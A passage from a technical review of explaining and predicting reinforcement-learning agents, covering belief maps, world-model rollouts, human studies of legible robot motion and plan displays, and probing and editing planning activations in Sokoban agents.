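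One reason to record an agent's expected outcomes during training is that running it afterward shows what it will do, but not which experiences made it value an action highly. If the agent was unlucky in its training games, its estimates may reflect outcomes that a new simulation won't reproduce.

### Building a belief map

Yau and colleagues start from Q-learning, a standard way to learn values. An agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, where the action with the highest value is $a^*$. It then updates its estimate:

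$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The belief map $H(s,a)$ has an entry for every combination of state and action that might come later, and it follows the same rule:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the combination the agent has just experienced and 0 everywhere else. The first rule adds up rewards and the second adds up visits, and both give less weight to later ones.

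Suppose a car approaches a side road, which costs 1 point, and then turns into it, which earns 10. All values and maps start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value and map for the first action, approaching, develop as follows:

| After | Value of approaching | Map entry for approaching | Map entry for turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second run | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
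| Many runs | 8 | 1 | 0.9 |

After the first run, turning has a value of 5 and an entry of 0.5 in its own map. In the second run, the car uses these numbers to update its estimates for approaching. The value becomes $-0.5 + 0.5 \times (-1 + 0.9 \times 5 + 0.5) = 1.5$, and the entry for turning becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

In every row, multiplying the map entries by their rewards gives the value. In the second row, for example, $0.75 \times (-1) + 0.225 \times 10 = 1.5$. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if this always holds:

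$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,\,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b)$$

where $R(x,b)$ is the reward for taking action $b$ in state $x$. They prove it by induction. At the start, everything is zero, so the two sides are equal. Now suppose they are equal before some update. The new map consists of $1-\alpha$ times the old map, plus $\alpha$ times the marker for the latest visit and the discounted map for the next step. Multiplied by the rewards, the old map gives the old value, the marker gives $r$, and the next map gives $Q(s',a^*)$. Together these make exactly the new value, so the two sides are still equal after the update.

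The guarantee holds throughout training, even while the values are badly wrong. But a reader can't treat the entries as probabilities until learning has settled. For example, the car turned in both of its first two runs, but the entry for turning was only 0.225.

Belief maps resemble an earlier idea, the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it as the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. If $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, the table of visits is $(I - \gamma T)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Yau and colleagues added a way to update the belief map in step with the agent's values, so that it matches what that particular agent has learned so far. The visits an agent should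 expect may also depend on other agents, as they do for a car in traffic. *MA-UITD* (2026) extends the successor representation to this case by weighting possible futures according to an agent's beliefs about what other agents will do.

### Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three small problems. In their simplified blackjack, the player can only take another card or stop. The reward depends partly on the dealer's hidden hand, so they added separate states for going bust, winning, tying and losing. This made the reward a fixed function of the state and action, as the proof requires.

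They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experiences. When each held a total of 7 against a dealer's 5, the second agent's map gave more weight than the first's to going bust after taking a card. No single card can take a total of 7 past 21, so the busts it expected must have come from cards it would take later. This agent stopped taking cards too early. The map shows a developer which expectation to correct, while a plan would have shown only that the agent was going to stop.

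A belief map records the outcomes an agent expects, and the agent intends at most some of them. For example, the agent expects to go bust if it takes an action that it avoids, so it would be odd to call going bust an intended outcome.

In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 coarse states. The simulator is deterministic, so rerunning it from the same start gives the same path, but the belief map included states that this path never visited. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the coarse states, since each covers many exact situations with different futures. The map therefore predicted the run less accurately than a simulation would.

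They also trained a Cartpole agent with a different method, which learns from whole episodes. In one state, its maps show pushing right as the better action, because pushing left risks drifting towards the edge. The Q-learning agent's maps for the same state show pushing left as better, because pushing right risks failure. Both could be correct, since the result of a push depends on what the agent does afterwards. A developer therefore can't use one agent's map to explain another agent, even one trained on the same task.

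In Taxi, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, the map shows several possible routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys. These narrow to a single shortest path as the taxi proceeds. Yau and colleagues show why the agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one case, the difference showed two separate routes that were equally good, the kind of tie in their theorem. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in the same place.

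When the maps are consistent, multiplying the difference between them by the rewards gives the difference in value, so the difference between the maps accounts for the agent's whole preference. However, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found in a user study that people often preferred complete explanations to ones that showed only the differences. The complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were of reasonable size.

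### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the values and maps are stored in tables and start at zero. Neural networks start from random numbers, so the map and the value disagree at first, and training makes them agree only approximately. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps for neural-network agents in Cartpole and Taxi. In Taxi, the comparisons between actions were similar to the table-based ones but fuzzier. They warn that such a map could lead somebody to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and make a harmful correction.

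The maps are also hard to scale to larger environments. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, which make 3,000 combinations. Each combination needs a map with 3,000 entries, so there are nine million entries in total. A computer can handle that, and a person can read one map at a time because the states correspond to places on a grid. An agent that sees through a camera has far more possible states, and they don't fit on a grid. Yau and colleagues suggest training maps over concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, but they leave this to future work.

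A belief map can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the future. If a road closes after training, the map will still show the car driving down it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. A belief map is a prediction of outcomes. Yau and colleagues proved that it is the prediction behind the agent's value, so if one is wrong, the other may be wrong in the same way.

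### Running the agent forward

An alternative is to simulate what the agent will do. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of the environment, either given or learned, to predict the states that follow from the agent's policy. Classifiers then translate these states into terms a user would understand, such as "next to a trap".

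A user can also ask why the agent didn't behave differently, for example by going right until it reached a wall and then up. The method raises the values of the actions the user suggested, but raises them less in states further from the agent's present state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the original. It then simulates both policies and lists the consequences that differ.

This approach works on an agent that has already finished training. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions about agents, uses it for this reason but notes that a simulator may not be available. However, a simulation with correct odds would not show the exaggerated risk of going bust that the poorly trained blackjack agent expects. Comparing the simulation with the belief map could reveal that the agent's expectations were wrong, which neither would show alone.

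Van der Waa and colleagues build a single path by following the most probable transition at each step. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that this ignores other possible outcomes. The omission can be serious in their version of Taxi, where each move has a one-in-ten chance of failing because of traffic but uses fuel even if it fails. In one situation, the taxi will most likely deliver its passenger at step 7, but it has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. A simulation that follows the most likely result of every move would show a successful trip.

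Their method instead estimates the probability of each event at each future step. It learns how likely the event is to occur within one step, within two steps, and so on, and finds the probability for a particular step by subtraction. This also shows when events are expected, which belief maps don't show because they add up visits over the whole future. With ten units of fuel, the taxi is likely to collect its passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With nine units, it will probably refuel first, and the pickup and delivery become likely only from step 18.

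Ruggeri and colleagues compared these estimates with exact calculations and judged them reliable. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event. But the largest errors in probability were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and as high as 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. Explaining why the taxi didn't go another way depends on the estimates for actions it didn't choose, so an individual explanation could be badly wrong.

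Ruggeri and colleagues train their explainer after the policy is finished, using further experience of the environment. Yau and colleagues' wording seems to rule out a post-hoc record of expected outcomes like this one. The explainer estimates what the policy will bring about, whereas a belief map shows the expected outcomes on which the agent's values were based.

Towers and colleagues stay closer to the agent's own values. They retrained agents for Atari video games so that the value network predicts the reward at each of the next 40 steps, and the retrained agents scored about as well as the originals. In Space Invaders, one agent expected points every eight or nine steps. The method works with screen images, which nobody has shown for belief maps. However, it shows only when the agent expects points, not what will produce them. It also describes the retrained agent, whose values are close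 but not identical to the original's.

### Imagined futures

Some agents can provide their own simulations because they learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how a program generates an imagined future, or rollout. The program encodes the current observation, then repeatedly draws an action from the policy and a next state from the model. A decoder can turn the predicted states into images for a person to watch.

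The information a rollout gives about an agent depends on how the agent used the world model. DreamerV3, a widely used method, trains its policy on futures predicted by its world model, so any mistakes in those predictions also affect the policy. Its rollouts can therefore show roughly what kind of futures the policy was trained on. If engineers fit a separate model afterwards just to explain an agent, the mistakes in that model give no information about the agent.

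Rollouts become less reliable as forecasts the further they go, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) added image reconstruction to MuZero, which plays games by searching through a learned model. The model became less accurate over longer simulations, but MuZero still played well because its planning corrected the errors. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that the imagined futures are accurate. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. Answering questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently may require simulating such states.

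Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, add a model that runs backwards. A user names the action they wanted, and the model generates an image of the situation that should have preceded it. They tested this with 70 people, who watched agents try to make coffee in a game after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. People who saw the generated images identified the cause of the problem in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for those who didn't.

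The researchers deliberately trained these agents to be brittle, in surroundings that never changed. The model therefore had only one familiar scene to reproduce, and the images might help less with an agent trained in many different places. Singh and colleagues also did not test whether restoring the scene would make the agent take the desired action. That test would give stronger evidence about what the agent's choice depended on.

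### Reading outcomes beside a plan

At the junction with a light, the best fixed plan was "go, wait", but an agent that reacted to the light never waited. If such an agent had learned a belief map, the map for "go" would eventually be split equally between turning left on green and turning right on red, with nothing for waiting. The map can include both branches, unlike a plan, which is a single sequence. But it doesn't show which states belong to the same route. If two routes overlap on a taxi's map, the agent could be going to follow one of them throughout or switch from one to the other halfway.

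For an agent that outputs plans, the greatest benefit of an outcome record may be that it shows what a plan's score depends on. For example, the log from the agent that reacted to the light made "go, left" look better than it was. A learner that averaged the visited states in that log, as well as the rewards, would record a green light after every "go, left". A reader could then see that the score depends on a green light, which isn't clear from the plan or the score alone. The Generative Planning Method's value network learns from similar logs. But it is a neural network that works from camera images, so an outcome record for it would lack Yau and colleagues' guarantee, and there would be no obvious way to display the states.

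An outcome record also helps a little with the goal reading. When the car passed a bakery on its way into the side road, multiplying the entries in its belief map by their rewards would show that the value came from the side road and none came from the bakery. But if a coffee-fetching robot is rewarded only for the finished coffee, the same calculation would give no value to the beans it collects, even though it collects them on purpose.

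The calculation also uses the reward that the designers wrote, which may not match the goal the agent has learned. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so a belief map would have put the agent's expected reward in a state that contained both. A reader would not have known whether the agent was running towards the coin or the end of the level.

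## Whether seeing a plan helps people predict an agent

A plan can accurately forecast what an agent will do and still mislead the person looking at it. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens. Most of these experiments come from robotics, where the practical worry is that someone will get in the way of a moving machine.

### Motion that people expect, and motion that gives the goal away

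*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. Someone who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight to the cup. But straight paths to the two cups begin much alike, so someone who doesn't know the goal has to wait to see which cup it is. If the hand swings out to the right, the goal is clear early on, but the path is longer and unexpected.

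In later work with a real robot, Dragan and other colleagues planned predictable motion by minimising a cost:

$$C[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \|\xi'(t)\|^2\, dt$$

Here $\xi$ is the robot's trajectory, meaning its posture at each time $t$, and $\xi'$ is how fast the posture changes. For a fixed duration and with no obstacles, the cheapest trajectory is the most direct one at constant speed. For legible motion, they maximised a different quantity:

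$$\frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi \text{ up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

$P$ is the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's real goal, $G_R$, after watching until time $t$. The planner calculates $P$ by inverse planning. The weight $f$ is larger near the start, when the observer most needs the information.

A small example shows how this relates to reward. An agent can step forwards or sideways, and each step costs 1. There are two equally probable goals, both five steps ahead, with one of them two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. The agent wants the left-hand goal. It can go forwards first and then left, or left first and then forwards. With a rationality parameter of 1, an observer's probability for the left-hand goal develops as follows:

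| After step | Forwards first | Left first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average over all seven steps | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Total cost to the agent | 7 | 7 |

Training on reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a route that an observer can read. If going forwards first earned even slightly more reward, a well-trained agent would always choose that route, even though it is less legible. The robot arm has a similar trade-off, because swinging out is more legible but less efficient than reaching straight.

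Showing the plan solves part of this problem, as long as the plan extends past the point where the routes diverge. The Generative Planning Method's driving plans cover only one second, so much of what a reader can learn from them depends on whether the car's early movements indicate which route it will take.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested their definitions with people who watched several characters move, one of them a robot, and the results confirmed that the two properties can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far a trajectory could depart from the expected one. Exaggerating the motion within that cap made it measurably more legible to novices, but motion beyond the cap confused them and left them much less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

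In a study of familiarization, Dragan and Srinivasa also found that watching a robot move made people significantly better at predicting its motion, but that the benefit depended on how natural the motion was. A plan display should therefore be able to improve people's predictions more than some practice at watching the robot does.

### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether these differences matter in a shared task. Eighteen people each worked with a two-armed robot to fill tea orders. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each person did the task three times, and the robot moved differently each time.

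Its motion was predictable in one round, legible in another, and merely functional in the remaining one, meaning that it reached the cup without hitting anything. The functional paths came from a standard algorithm that samples postures at random until it finds a way through. The researchers generated several such paths for each reach and chose the least legible.

The main measure was coordination time, the time from the robot's first movement until the person identified the right cup. When the two cups stood close together, legible motion cut this time by 33 per cent compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. Functional motion was by far the slowest. When the cups stood far apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

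Most of the time saved was lost by the end of the task, because some people who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure. Total task time was not significantly shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion.

People were poor judges of why the motion had helped them. They tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, although it was less direct, and some called the predictable motion inefficient. Ratings of predictability and legibility were correlated at 0.91. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, so they ran an online follow-up in which 16 people did not have to guess a cup. They imagined how the robot would reach, then watched both motions, and chose the predictable one as the better match about 70 per cent of the time.

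People who agree on a questionnaire that "the agent did what I expected" may only mean that they found the agent easy to work with. A better test is to ask people to predict what the agent will do before it moves, and score their predictions.

Some participants also saw intentions in the random motion. They said that the robot was searching before it chose, that it was playing on purpose, or that it had tricked them. One had the impression that it had "a mind of its own, along with its own agenda", and a couple of people rated this program the most intelligent of the three. The algorithm had no such agenda, and the paths were misleading because the researchers had picked the misleading ones. If people see purpose in a random search, then a learned plan looking purposeful to them is weak evidence that it expresses a purpose.

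### Drawing the path in front of the robot

The studies described so far changed how the robot moved. Other studies don't change the motion but show people the path in advance, which is closer to reading a plan.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), 32 people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways. Without a display, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they thought it was about to hit something. With a monitor, they saw a 3D model of the arm in a series of future poses, coloured from light to dark blue to show the order, and could turn the view with a mouse. With a headset, they saw the same poses laid over the real table and could walk around it. The real arm stayed still in both display conditions.

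Accuracy alone can be misleading here, since someone who presses the button every time will catch every collision. Rosen and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of colliding motions that a person flags, $F$ is the proportion of safe motions they flag, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who flags 80 per cent of the collisions and 20 per cent of the safe motions has a $d'$ of about 1.7. If they can't tell the two apart, their $d'$ is zero, however many motions they flag.

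| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Seconds per judgement | not comparable | 19.4 | 12.0 |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives on the first three measures, and faster than the monitor. (The abstract puts the time saved at 62 per cent. But 7.4 seconds out of 19.4 is 38 per cent, which is the figure in the later journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*.)

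The monitor result matters more for the question of plans. People who could study the arm's entire future path on a screen were not significantly more accurate, and no more confident, than people who only watched the arm. Many complained that moving the view around with a mouse was cumbersome and confusing. The comparison favoured the monitor, because everybody did the task without a display first and so had already seen the 14 motions once. People can also misread a correct plan. Those with the headset still misjudged about one motion in four, although the display showed exactly the path the robot had planned.

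Like the people at the monitor, a passenger who looks at a line on a car's dashboard screen has to match a drawing to the world outside. The passenger's task is easier in one respect, because it is simpler to tell whether a line turns left at a junction than whether an elbow will clear a block partly hidden behind another. The monitor result therefore doesn't show that screens in cars are useless, and only experiments with passengers could measure how much they help.

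A display did change what people managed to do around a moving drone. Michael Walker and colleagues published the study in 2018, and one of them, Szafir, details the results in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (2019). Sixty people shared a room with the drone. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018), they had eight minutes to string beads in a set colour order, moving between six workstations. The drone used the same stations and had priority, so when it approached, the person had to stop and go elsewhere. People who could anticipate where it was going would lose less time.

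Everybody wore a headset, but each of the five groups saw something different in it:

| What the headset showed | Time lost to interruptions, compared with no graphics | Rated usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path as waypoints, with arrival and departure times | Significantly less | 6.96 |
| Arrow for the drone's immediate movement | Significantly less | 6.67 |
| Virtual features that let the drone "look" where it was going | Significantly less | 5.83 |
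| Map of the drone's present position | No significant difference | 4.21 |
| No graphics | (baseline) | not asked |

This is good evidence that seeing a plan can improve people's behaviour and not just their opinions. The baseline was fair, since the drone always turned to face its direction of flight and people knew this. The map was a further control because it added graphics to people's view without any information about the future, and it didn't clearly help.

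The arrow showed only the drone's immediate movement, yet it also cut the time people lost. An agent that outputs one action at a time can sometimes supply such an arrow, as the soft actor-critic car could with its single setpoint. The full path was the only display that people rated significantly clearer than the baseline about the drone's intent. But Szafir reports no significant difference between path and arrow in time lost, so the study doesn't establish that the later steps of a plan are worth showing.

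In an earlier experiment, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong fitted drones with several kinds of simple visual signal to show their direction of flight and asked people to predict where the drones would go. Three of the designs made people significantly faster and more accurate than no signal (*Communicating directionality in flying robots*, 2015).

NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a newer system by Sonia Chacko and Vikram Kapila that needs only a phone. It draws a mobile robot's destination, planned route and safety zone over the camera image. Fifty-eight people watched scenes and answered questions about where the robot was going, which objects would be in its way and where it would be safe to stand. They scored 86.5 per cent on average, and more than 96 per cent said the display improved their understanding.

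The university presents this as evidence that people became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but describes no comparison group. The display showed the answers to several of the questions, such as where the robot was going. The score shows that people can read the graphics, but not how well they would have done by just watching the robot.

### Explaining an agent that learned from rewards

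These robots' planned paths show an observer where the robots will go. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied explanations of why an agent acts. Their agent had learned from rewards to play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it had to choose one of four quadrants to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

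The 124 participants had no background in AI. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw the game with reward bars, which split the expected score for each action into types such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged". The fourth saw the game with both maps and bars. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received.

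At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen everything scored significantly higher than those who had seen only the game. Reward bars helped people understand what the agent was trying to do. Of the 46 people who wrote that it tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent's values had also seen them. The agent expected large penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, though it never hit a friendly fort unless it had to. It had learned to expect these penalties while it still explored by acting at random and sometimes hit friendly forts.

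But better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve with experience in any group. At some decisions, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right. At others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. At three decisions, the people who saw everything did worst and those who saw only the game did best. One participant from the game-only group correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the object with the lowest health, while others tried to account for all the maps and bars. The group that saw everything ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

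People saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. That is a harder test than reading a plan. If the agent had displayed its next move beforehand, people could have copied it without understanding the agent. For an agent that outputs plans, the equivalent test would be to ask people where it will go after the displayed plan ends, or what it would do if the road were closed.

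Anderson and colleagues' result also suggests that different displays help people understand different things about an agent. People learned something about the agent's aims from reward bars, including an error that no plan would have shown, but they couldn't reliably predict its next move from them. The waypoints in front of the drone showed its next move and nothing about its purpose, which was enough for somebody stringing beads.

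### Trust in a plan that is wrong

In the tea experiment, the robot reached for the same cups in the same order with all three kinds of motion, and every reach took equally long, so it was equally reliable in every round. Yet people rated it significantly more trustworthy when its motion was predictable or legible than when it was merely functional. They may have had some reason to, because one of the statements was about trusting the robot to do the right thing "at the right time", and an erratic reach makes the timing hard to judge. Still, the result shows that making an agent easier to read can raise trust in it without making it more dependable.

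People can also trust a robot more than its behaviour justifies. Dragan and colleagues had expected people to keep still while the robot moved erratically, but most carried on working beside it. The researchers suggest that the laboratory setting may have made people trust the robot too much. People rated legible and predictable motion as equally safe, so knowing sooner what the robot is reaching for doesn't necessarily make them feel safer.

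The danger of displaying a plan is that people may believe it when they should not, and average accuracy can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car does what its plan shows on 90 out of 100 trips. One passenger always believes the plan, so he is right on 90 trips. Another also watches the road. She doubts 6 of the 10 wrong plans, but also 12 of the 90 right ones, so she is right on only 84 trips. The first passenger does better on overall accuracy, although he would never step in when the plan was wrong. Rosen and colleagues' measure of sensitivity, applied to spotting wrong plans, ranks her higher, with a score of about 1.4 compared with his zero.

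An experiment on over-trust therefore has to include wrong plans and count them separately, which the display studies above don't do. Rosen and colleagues' arm never moved while its plan was on display, so it couldn't depart from that plan, and neither Szafir nor NYU Tandon describes a condition in which the robot left the path that people saw. The studies support the claim that people benefit from correct plans, but they don't test how people react when an agent abandons the plan it displayed, which is important for agents that replan.

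Asking people how much they trust an agent can't replace testing whether they can predict what it will do. In their study of generated images, Singh and colleagues treated better recognition of an agent's failures and greater trust in the agent as separate hypotheses. An explanation of why an agent fails may well help people recognize its failures by lowering their trust in it.

### Learned policies in front of readers

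No published study appears to have shown people the plans of a reward-trained plan generator and tested what they could predict from them. One may exist, because research on learned robot policies is a large and quickly growing field. The experiments that come closest to testing Zhang and colleagues' claim about their driving plans each lack something the test needs.

Some studies use reinforcement-learning agents but don't show people the agents' plans. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched videos of two reward-trained agents at different stages of learning and reported what they thought the agents were learning. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) examines when a person should stop an agent and take over. The timing of a takeover is a good measure of whether somebody understands an agent, because a person who trusts it too much will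 take over too late. The paper gives people a summary of the agent's policy, chosen to help with that decision, and calls the first results promising. In the driving task, however, what people believed about the agent's policy differed significantly from how they thought a human should drive. The paper describes a planned extension of the study to other tasks.

Other studies use policies that predict sequences of actions but learned them from demonstrations. In *REALM* (2025), a robot arm sampled 50 possible futures of 64 steps each to estimate whether it needed help. People didn't have to read these futures, because coloured lights near the gripper showed what sort of help to give. Red meant that they should choose between two paths. This may be more practical than displaying the futures, since 50 overlapping paths would be hard to take in at a glance, but it means people can't see whether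 the robot has good grounds for its confidence. The paper suggests that future versions might let people take over on their own initiative when the robot is mistakenly confident. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) also uses policies trained on demonstrations, and is about stepping in before a policy goes wrong.

An experiment modeled on the drone study would provide the missing evidence. One group of passengers would see the driving agent's full plan of twenty setpoints, another would see only the first setpoint as an arrow, and a third would see just the road. All the passengers would predict where the car was about to go. The researchers would then score the predictions separately for moments when the agent kept its plan and moments when it switched.

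## Experiments that intervene on plans inside networks

A plan can help people predict an agent's behavior without affecting that behavior. Suppose a car has a separate program that tracks its movements and draws a line on the dashboard to show where it will probably go. The line might be right on every trip, but redrawing it would not change the car's route, because the line isn't connected to the steering.

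A stricter test is to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The match matters because almost any damage to a network will change its behaviour. If researchers edit a car's plan so that it turns left, and the car drives in circles, they have disrupted the network without showing that the car follows the plan. These experiments change the agent and keep its environment the same, whereas Ward and colleagues tested intention by changing the environment.

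An agent that outputs no plan can also take this test, provided that researchers can find a plan among the numbers inside its network.

### Reading and editing activations

When a neural network processes an observation, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read one feature of interest from them. To decide between classes such as "up", "down" and "never", it gives each class a score:

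$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. For each class, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the network's.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer from whatever the activations contain about the scene. A linear probe can do little more than pick up information that the network has already made explicit. Even then, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. In a study of robot models, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could decode the models' grounding, roughly the link between words and things in the scene, with over 99 per cent success. The paper concludes that the models' problem was in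 the later part that produces actions.

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers can edit the activations while the network is running. The simplest edit adds the probe's own weights:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

With two activations, $g = (1, 2)$, and weights $w_{\text{up}} = (0.5, -1)$, the score for "up" is $-1.5$. After the edit, the activations are $(1.5, 1)$ and the score rises to $-0.25$. The network then continues its calculation from the edited activations. If the agent goes up, the network probably also uses the direction that the probe found in the activations.

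### A plan that the agent never outputs

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to finish.

The agent outputs one move at a time: up, down, left or right. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game. Its network has three layers, which it runs three times for each move. Each layer keeps a memory arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

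Bush and colleagues guessed that if such an agent planned, it would record two things about each square: whether it would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether it would later push a box off the square and in which direction. They ran the agent through whole episodes to see what it did, then trained probes to predict this from the activations at earlier moments. For each square, a probe received only that square's 32 activations.

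The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore scored each class separately with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, and averaged the scores. They also trained baseline probes on the picture of the board. The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better, so they were not just computing the solution from the positions of the boxes. Adding the neighbouring squares as input helped the baseline probes a lot but the activation probes very little, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square at that square.

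When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route and then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked. The paths seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. The researchers chose these examples, and people can see patterns in arrows as easily as in Zhang and colleagues' driving lines. But Bush and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the probes' predictions. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the predictions became more accurate over those rounds. The agent had received no new information, so the improvement must have come from its own calculation.

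Then they tried to steer it. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent would normally take the short one. At every step they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with random weights of similar size. These are the success rates in per cent, over 200 levels of each kind:

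| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six cases, so disturbing the agent near the short route was sometimes enough to send it the other way. This makes the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer less impressive. The results for the third layer are hard to explain by disturbance, and the agent still had to finish the puzzle. In the examples shown, probes on the edited network also found a new plan, so the agent seems to have changed its route because its plan had changed.

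### Harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network with the same design on ordinary hard levels, which an agent can't solve by pushing each box to the nearest target. They call a plan causally represented if a simple probe can extract it from the network and editing the network's state changes the agent's actions to match. Their probe for box movements was over 90 per cent accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

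Adding a fixed set of weights was not enough to steer the agent on these levels. They instead made the smallest edit that raises a direction's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. The next table gives the probes' F1 scores, and the percentage of cases in which an edit changed the agent's action accordingly:

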